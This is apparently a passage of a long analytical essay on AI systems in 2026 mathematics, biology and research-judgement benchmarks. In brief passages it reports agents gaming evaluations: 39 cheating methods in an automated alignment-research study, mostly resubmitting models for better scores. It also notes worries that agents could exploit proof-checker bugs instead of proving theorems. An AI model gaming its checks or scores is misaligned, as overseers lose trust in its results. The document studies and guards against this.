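It is still unclear whether the proof contains a new concept. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. His first impression of the proof was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.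 Both descriptions suggest a new connection more than a new type of mathematics. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers the proof still too long and rough for anyone to judge what new ideas it offers. Alpöge released only Lean code because the written version was more than 250,000 pages long.

Mathematicians could start by listing the definitions in the code that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and counting how often the proof uses each one. But a heavily used definition might be only a convenient abbreviation, so someone would still have to work out what it does.

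Rubinstein was one of many people who checked that the proof is correct. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain these tools certify the proof on the basis of four checks:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
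- Several proof checkers accepted every step.

Comparing the statements matters because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and the choice of checkers matters too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, which led some people to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof with a mathematical guarantee that it can't accept a false proof. This keeps the false-positive rate close to zero even when the system producing the proofs might look for loopholes.

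Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the same day and had no such protection. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### Elliptic curves, class groups and HAWK

Some results in 2026 came from applying a known technique more effectively. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, such as (3, 5). The tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), and repeating such constructions produces infinitely many more points. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 1.

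High-rank curves are extremely hard to find. The record had reached 29, and the last advance before AI took people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Claude then broke the record in days with curves of rank at least 30 and 31, Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives a curve that has 32 independent points and a 71-digit coefficient.

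Checking such a curve is far easier than finding it. A computer substitutes each point into the equation, then calculates a 32-by-32 matrix from the points. If the matrix's determinant isn't zero, the points are independent, which proves that the rank is at least 32.

The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies, a co-author of the latest record, pioneered in 2006. A November headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, presents the race as a sign of AI's current limits. The records are good evidence that AI can improve a search, but they don't settle whether ranks have a maximum. Answering that larger question probably requires a different kind of idea.

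In December 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation. In numbers of the form a + b√−5, for instance, 6 factors as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

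*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that nobody had yet deployed. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so a lack of human attention doesn't explain the result.

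### Hundreds of problems at once

Reports of single successes don't show how often the same system failed. OpenAI released some of this information in October, when its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and it at least partly solved 372, or about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems posed.

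Each result took about 1 to 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model solved about one problem in 11, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the full cost per result was between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still cheap for research. At the same rough prices, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million to $13 million.

The 9% figure also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, since an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Some of the proofs may be wrong. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had needed to be withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

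Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, so the model can't have produced most of them by finding a single example through luck. Judging how much guidance the model had is harder, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### How the cases compare

The table also includes the August result on the zeros of the zeta function. Dashes mark missing details.

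| Result (2026) | Model | Inference compute or cost | Human guidance | Verifier | Source of the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Internal OpenAI model | Several budgets tested afterwards | Choice of problems | Outside mathematicians | Known number theory, applied to geometry |
| HAWK attack (July) | Claude Mythos Preview | 60 hours, about $100,000 | One researcher | — | — |
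| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | Unreleased Claude | 31 million output tokens | Mostly encouragement from a non-mathematician | Number theorists | Combination of earlier papers |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Internal OpenAI model, updated during the run | 130 billion output tokens, 88 hours | Staff divided, redirected and briefed the agents | Lean | Similar to a published human method |
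| Elliptic curve records (August to November) | Claude for ranks 30 and 31 | Days for Claude's curves | — | Arithmetic on the listed points | Technique from 2006 |
| OpenAI's batch of 372 (October) | Internal OpenAI model | 1 to 20 million tokens each | Mostly a single prompt | Lean for 42% | — |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | — | — | Two expert mathematicians | Lean | Route that experts expected |
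| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Internal version of Claude | — | Months of work by one expert | Lean and several other checkers | Analogy with a known proof, otherwise unclear |
| Cohen–Lenstra, one case (December) | Internal version of Gemini 4 | — | One expert | Computer check of the main theorems | — |

The token counts differ by a factor of thousands, but the problems are also different, so it is impossible to calculate what the extra computation achieved. Human expertise may have replaced some of the computation. In September, two mathematicians using AI and a company with 10,000 agents were making progress on closely related equations at the same time. This comparison comes closest to showing how much inference compute can substitute for expertise, but the two efforts used different models and may not have been independent.

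The developers haven't disclosed how much compute they used to train these internal models, so the results can't be added to a regression like that of Mertens and colleagues. A comparison with a weaker model would at least show whether the newer training was necessary. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra write out the finished Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, but it didn't report having 10,000 copies of Astra try to find a proof. It also didn't report results with 1,000 agents. The only reported comparison is in the later tests on the unit distance problem, which varied inference compute alone.

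Failures are also more informative when reports include how much work the system did. OpenAI's agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including all the other open Millennium problems, but OpenAI moved agents off those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The agents' failure to solve the other problems is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't have solved them.

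The proofs whose ideas people can already trace don't refute Zahavy's argument about new premises, because none of them started from premises as foreign to earlier work as the equivalence principle was. But they weaken a broader version of his argument. If connecting known ideas is enough to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture, a system can do important research without making the kind of jump he describes.

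### First Proof

The nearest thing to a controlled trial was *First Proof*, in February 2026. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research whose answers they had proved but never published. They kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems. Models therefore couldn't have learned the answers from their training data, and companies couldn't choose only the questions their models solved.

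OpenAI first thought an internal model had probably answered six of the ten questions correctly, then accepted that one of the six answers was wrong. Google DeepMind entered an agent called Aletheia, and most of the experts who assessed its work judged six answers correct. These results predate the unit distance proof by three months, so they measure AI's ability early in the year.

The mistaken sixth answer shows why the sealed solutions were useful. The proof looked expert and had convinced the company that produced it, and there was no Lean version to expose the error. OpenAI's staff had also suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some questions they selected the best of several attempts, so the score partly reflects human judgement.

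The ten questions had fairly short proofs, and the people who set them knew each one was solvable. The trial tested whether a system could find a proof once an expert had identified a good question. It did not test choosing the question or, for the most part, inventing new concepts. The teams used whatever models, budgets and human help they liked. To measure how much the model and the budget each contribute, the organisers of a future round could ask every team to run the same sealed questions on two models, and on one model with two budgets.

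## Case reports from laboratory science, and what scientists report

The organisers of *First Proof* already knew the answers to the questions they set, whereas in a laboratory usually nobody knows the answer until someone runs an experiment. A few AI systems have proposed biological hypotheses that experiments later supported. The cases differ in how much of the hypothesis scientists had already published and how much the experiments established.

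### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first finding from its new molecular biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's team had Claude Mythos 5 search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The team gave it one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, and its agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The "950 agents" reported in headlines were 949 separate sessions. They used 215.6 million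 tokens, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used 130 billion output tokens.

The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and wrote 19 reports for people to review. The finding that Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, when it noticed a repeating pattern. Before reporting it, the agent checked how many repeats there were, whether they matched any known system, and whether anyone had already published on them.

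Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system adapted for gene editing, in which an array stores RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its targets.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the work, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why noticing the repeats was useful. Ordinary genome-mining software searches for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. A human expert would spot them but can't read that much DNA. Yoon and colleagues also traced the model's ability to notice the repeats to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA.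 A model processes many repeated strings while learning to predict text, so this skill probably came from training. Inference compute then let the agents apply it to far more DNA than a person could inspect. A single campaign can't show how much a smaller run or a weaker model would have found.

Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function. But the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. According to Anthropic, the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a reason to investigate ART further, but no experiment has shown it editing a gene.

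CRISPR itself is an example of how much work can remain at this stage. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that they are part of an immune system, and turned the system into a programmable cutting tool in 2012.

### Who discovered it

Earlier work partly implied the hypothesis. Biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often sit beside a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that produces non-coding RNA, and earlier studies had identified ART's enzyme. Anthropic bases its claim of novelty on the partner protein and the array.

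Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that claim. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions researchers who say they have studied the same structures since 2022. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and says these documents describe essentially the same finding. He doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

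Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary by Newsroom America. As in Buckmaster's case, outsiders can't check this without access to the training data, nor can they compare the two findings until Mestre's work is public.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said AI systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive and thought the finding deserved further investigation.

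O'Donnell (2026), in *MIT Technology Review*'s *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, makes the broader objection that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, while microscopes and supercomputers count as tools. To some people this misdescribes science, where new knowledge more typically comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. O'Donnell still considers it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could narrow 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring.

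The objection is partly about credit, but also about what caused the finding. Without the database, the earlier work on the enzyme and the scientists at the bench, the agents would have had nothing to search and no way to test what they found. But the database had already existed, and nobody had published the array. As in Lewontin's example of one man laying bricks while another mixes the mortar, it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the finding belongs to each contributor. It would be more useful to give the same database and brief to a weaker model, and to human experts with ordinary software, then count the worthwhile reports from each.

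### Hypotheses that scientists had half published

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise or combine them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. The ratings rose as the system used more inference compute. But the system awarded the ratings itself, so their rise is only weak evidence that the hypotheses improved.

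Stanford HAI counts three biomedical areas in which experiments supported the co-scientist's proposals. One resembled *First Proof* because the laboratory had an unpublished result. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. The DNA codes for its own protein shell but needs a phage's tail to enter a new cell. Penadés wanted to know how the same DNA could reach very different species, and his team had found that the shells can take tails from phages that infect different hosts. After two days, the co-scientist ranked that explanation first.

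The answer wasn't available to the system, but most of the findings behind it were. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system's input included a 2023 paper in which the team had already described the DNA taking tails from phages. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, but in separate parts, and that the system put them together. The remaining step was to propose that the tails came from more than one kind of phage. That idea was useful and had taken the team years to reach and test, but it was a much smaller step than proposing that the DNA used phage tails at all. The team published its experimental work in the journal *Cell* later in 2025.

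In the second area, liver fibrosis, the co-scientist suggested drugs that alter how cells read their genes. Some reduced signs of scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. The novelty here was more doubtful. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. In the third area, a compound called KIRA6 inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Experts had helped choose which of the system's candidates to test, so the result depended partly on their judgement.

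FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, went a step further with Robin, which revised its proposals after seeing experimental results. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb and colleagues describe using the system to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's literature agents suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs, and an analysis agent used the data to pick out one that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed more drugs, and one of them, ripasudil, worked better in the cells than the first.

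Doctors in Japan were already using ripasudil to treat glaucoma, and researchers had studied ROCK inhibitors in other eye diseases. FutureHouse claimed that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of macular degeneration. The hypothesis therefore proposes a new use for a known drug, by a mechanism that scientists could have pieced together from the literature. The cell tests make the idea more plausible, but only a clinical trial can show whether the drug helps patients.

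Of the items on Gangloff's list, these proposals are closest to connections between distant fields, though the fields here were rarely very distant. A system trained on far more papers than any person could read has an advantage at this kind of work. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest breakthroughs so far cluster in fields with good existing data. It also reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model with 40 billion. This complicates the case for compute, though parameter count isn't the same as training compute.

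### When each test is slow and says little

In mathematics and programming, a system can check a candidate solution almost as soon as it generates it. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Despite several laboratory confirmations, they describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

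Slow experiments limit long chains of reasoning most. If a theory takes 30 steps, each depending on the last, and a laboratory needs two weeks to check each step, the chain takes more than a year however fast the model thinks. Running more tests in parallel can reduce the number of mistaken steps but can't remove the wait between steps.

Laboratory assays also give only partial information about whether a proposal is right, whereas a Lean proof rarely needs a second check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a system's proposals are right, and that an assay gives a positive result for 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. By the reasoning used earlier for imperfect verifiers, only about 30% of the positive results would come from right proposals. Among proposals that also passed a second, independent assay of the same quality, the share would rise to 77%, but this would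 take another round of work. Negative results are ambiguous too, since a good drug can fail at the wrong dose or in the wrong kind of cell.

Zitnik and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback during investigations that last days to months. They envision scientists choosing the experiments while the AI keeps checking its hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to which test.

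Some laboratory problems come closer to the conditions in mathematics. A protein binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, and attachment is fairly easy to measure. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that Claude designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets and that 22 to 35% of its designs bound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and that the field's usual success rate is 10 to 15%, according to Anthropic. At those rates, a laboratory would need about three to five tests per success instead of seven to ten.

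The comparison isn't controlled, because other groups work on different targets with different budgets. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing per target, or roughly 2,500 hours on an H100 chip. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2. Much of this computing went to specialised models that Claude directed to design proteins and predict their structures. Claude could use them to screen designs before anyone made a protein, so inference compute could reduce the number of laboratory tests. No comparably good simulator exists for most biological hypotheses, including those about what ART does.

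### More proposals or better ranking

When testing is the bottleneck and a laboratory picks proposals at random, more proposals of the same quality don't increase the number of right ones it tests. In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 1,000 proposals a week, of which 2% are right, and the laboratory can run 20 assays a week. It tests 0.4 right proposals a week on average. If the system made 10,000 proposals a week, the average would still be 0.4, and the queue would be longer.

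In the next case, the system scores its proposals and the laboratory tests the top 20. The scores of right and wrong proposals follow bell curves of equal width, and right proposals score higher on average. A "fair" ranking places a right proposal above a wrong one 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one standard deviation between the averages of the two curves. A "good" ranking does so 92% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of two standard deviations. The table gives the average number of right proposals among the 20 tested.

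| Proposals per week | Random choice | Fair ranking | Good ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 2% are right | 0.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 10,000, of which 2% are right | 0.4 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 10,000, where only 0.2% of the extra 9,000 are right | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

Improving the ranking from fair to good triples the yield, while generating ten times as many proposals doesn't quite double it. With a fair ranking and 1,000 proposals, doubling the assays to 40 raises the yield to 4.3. More proposals help if the ranking carries some information and the extra proposals are as good as the first ones.

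The last row describes what may happen when a system has already used its best ideas. Wrong proposals that score high by chance displace right ones, and the laboratory finds fewer right ones than it would have with the original 1,000. A sensible system would avoid some of this loss by taking into account that later proposals are less likely to be right.

Extra inference compute can go into making proposals or judging them, and in this example judging them better helps more. But the example doesn't show that a given amount of compute would produce the better ranking. If a model doesn't know enough to tell a good hypothesis from a bad one, deliberating longer may only make it more confident in its first impression. The number of assays also limits the gain, since even a perfect ranking can't yield more than 20 right proposals a week.

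### A growing backlog of hypotheses

Scientists' accounts suggest that many laboratories have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

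The 16-point gap between 41% and 25% is too large to be due to chance if the 637 respondents were a random sample, since the margin of error on the gap would be about 6 points. But the sample probably wasn't random, because scientists who use AI a lot may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

Self-reports are good evidence of what scientists do every day and where they feel held up. They are weaker evidence of time saved, because people have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR tested such guesses in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but measurements showed it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the size of the misjudgement is still a reason for caution about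 the seven hours.

The backlog figures can't show that AI caused the growth either. A laboratory's backlog also grows if it loses funding or staff, and scientists who never use AI may have growing backlogs too. If most of the waiting hypotheses are good, laboratories need more capacity to test them. If most are poor, AI has made it easier to write down ideas that nobody should test, and laboratories need better ways to choose among them. Researchers could find out which is true by testing a random sample from the backlog alongside the hypotheses that scientists or AI systems had ranked highest.

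## Tests of research judgement

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test needs someone to pick out the promising ones. AI researchers often call this skill "research taste". It includes choosing a question, telling good ideas from poor ones, and designing experiments that would answer the question. Models do much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### Choosing between research proposals

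*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals were about AI safety, where many questions have no measurable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as why new attacks get past defences that score well on benchmarks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

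Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both are among the leaders on general benchmarks.

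Fable 5 agreed with the researchers much less often when both proposals answered the same question. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of these 18 pairs, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often favoured the more direct answer anyway. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the problem is their tendency to favour direct answers to the prompt.

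### What 92 pairs can show

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will average 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052,

or about five percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%, which puts Fable 5 right at the edge. If all 19 models were guessing independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all. Similarly, the lowest score, about 41%, doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

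The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported. The human estimate comes from 85 pairs and has its own standard error of nearly five points, so the 17-point gap has a standard error of about seven and is unlikely to be luck. But the benchmark can't rank the models, because separating a model at 60% from one at 55% would take roughly 800 pairs.

### How far to trust the experts

One objection is that the experts' labels are unreliable. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Baig and colleagues found that in 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work.

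The 77% therefore reflects researchers' performance only on pairs that at least one of them found clear, so it is a poor guide to how well they would do on an ordinary choice. The comparison also somewhat favours the researchers, since they could talk to a colleague before settling on a score and the models could not.

Noisy labels don't explain the gap, though. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

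q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A model that agrees with such labels 60% of the time would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. The gap between 87% and 64% is larger than the measured one, because errors in the labels pull every score towards 50%.

This calculation fails if researchers make the same mistakes. People who trained in the same programmes may favour the same fashionable topics, and so could agree often and still be wrong. To find out whether they are, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which produced anything useful.

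### Ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review both human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, which came from either a model or a person. Blind reviewers then scored the finished projects. The scores of the model's ideas fell more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, which wiped out the advantage they had before they were carried out. The models involved are now very old, so the size of the drop may have changed. Still, the result suggests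 that any study that judges only proposals may overrate models' ideas.

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can propose solutions to research problems without looking anything up. It draws on 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A model turned each paper's abstract into a problem statement that left out the solution. Other models then proposed methods, and critic models sent weak drafts back for revision. The models succeeded on over 70% of the problems but matched the published approach on fewer than 19%.

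Mishra and colleagues interpret the low match rate as a sign that models were solving problems and not just recalling solutions. That interpretation depends on the 70% figure being right. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the models proposing solutions, and nobody ran the experiments. A plausible method that doesn't work would count as a success without matching the published one.

They checked the approach in a blind study with 20 researchers, using papers submitted to the following year's conference. Leaving out ties, the researchers thought the model's method more likely to solve the problem than the human one in 73.5% of comparisons, and more original in 65.2%. The difference in feasibility was not significant. This fits the first of Si, Yang and Hashimoto's results, but the human methods had usually been tested and the models' had not. The experts were also comparing descriptions,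 and models are very good at writing descriptions that answer a stated problem.

The models did badly on problems that needed an analogy from a distant field, one of Gangloff's sources of mathematical ideas. Seven months later, a much stronger model made such a connection in the unit distance proof, so this limit may not last.

### When trial and error can replace judgement

Models that struggle to pick good safety proposals can still do good safety research if they can measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open-weight models. For each kind, five agents proposed and tested training methods, with each attempt taking about 30 minutes on one chip. A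 separate program scored the trained models on several benchmarks, and the agents could read each other's results. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods. Giving the agents a researcher's idea as a starting point made no noticeable difference.

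A simple calculation shows how much those scores matter. Suppose a researcher thinks of 150 ideas whose quality follows a bell curve. The best will be about 2.6 standard deviations above average. Suppose also that the researcher's impressions of the ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with their true quality. If the researcher can't test the ideas, the one that looks best will be only about 1.3 standard deviations above average. Someone with no judgement could do as well by testing seven of the ideas at random and keeping the best.

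The search systems that work towards a fixed score have the same advantage, which depends on tests being quick and accurate. If each test takes a month, seven tests take most of a year, and good judgement becomes valuable again. If the score is noisy, some of the winner's margin is luck. Agents also exploited this noise. Chen and colleagues found 39 methods that cheated, and 26 of them involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score.

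Many research tasks have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research on these tasks could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. More attempts wouldn't help, for the same reason they don't help when a verifier accepts too many wrong answers.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

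*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures judgement by results instead of expert opinion. Its eight AI research tasks include choosing training data for a language model. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, so coding skill has little effect on the comparison. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. For each task, the benchmark compares how long the model and the best human expert take to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour result gets a multiplier of 2.

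The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Here judgement clearly does grow with general capability. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about every three months. The newest models are mainly reaching good results sooner. The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

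The tasks still allow much trial and error, because the model sees a score after each experiment. Without these scores, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half on four tasks, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts were also better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

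Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Neither these nor the human experts' submissions contained a component that was missing from the literature. The tasks evidently reward combining known methods well, so they can't show much about theory formation.

In *First Proof*, people chose the problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested whether models could both come up with research questions and design studies in political economy, comparing their work with a leading political scientist's published research. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

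Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested on a larger scale how well models choose research directions. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and together wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals fell well short of what researchers in those areas published in 2026, both in their ideas and in the earlier work they drew on. *TastyBench*, a project from December 2025, had models predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of a paper's worth.

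Both tests reward a model for predicting what a field will do next. That is useful, but it isn't the same as asking a good question. A proposal like the equivalence principle would have scored badly in 1907, because almost nobody else was working on anything similar. Low scores are therefore better evidence that models choose different questions from researchers than that they choose worse ones.

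### Whether more reasoning improves judgement

Extra reasoning improved Fable 5's choices between safety proposals. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. None of the other four models tested this way improved in both formats. Each 12-point gain represents only about 11 more correct pairs, and both formats used the same pairs, so the second result isn't an independent confirmation. The models also used no more than several thousand tokens per judgement, compared with the millions in AISI's experiments.

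Jaffe and Sherburn tried much larger amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose across three effort settings, and rose again when they made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. That last step multiplied its efficiency by 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model's behaviour did change in sensible ways, as it read more widely and, before an experiment, often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions under which it would stop early.

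Mishra and colleagues found that repeated criticism and revision did as well as reinforcement learning on a separate set of 2,645 research-planning problems, up to a ceiling. Together with the gains in *Proof of Time*, this suggests that longer reasoning can improve some kinds of research judgement. None of these experiments tested whether it helps a model choose a better question. Researchers could test that by having one model choose from the same set of questions with different token budgets, from thousands to millions, and then funding work on both its choices and a random sample of the questions.
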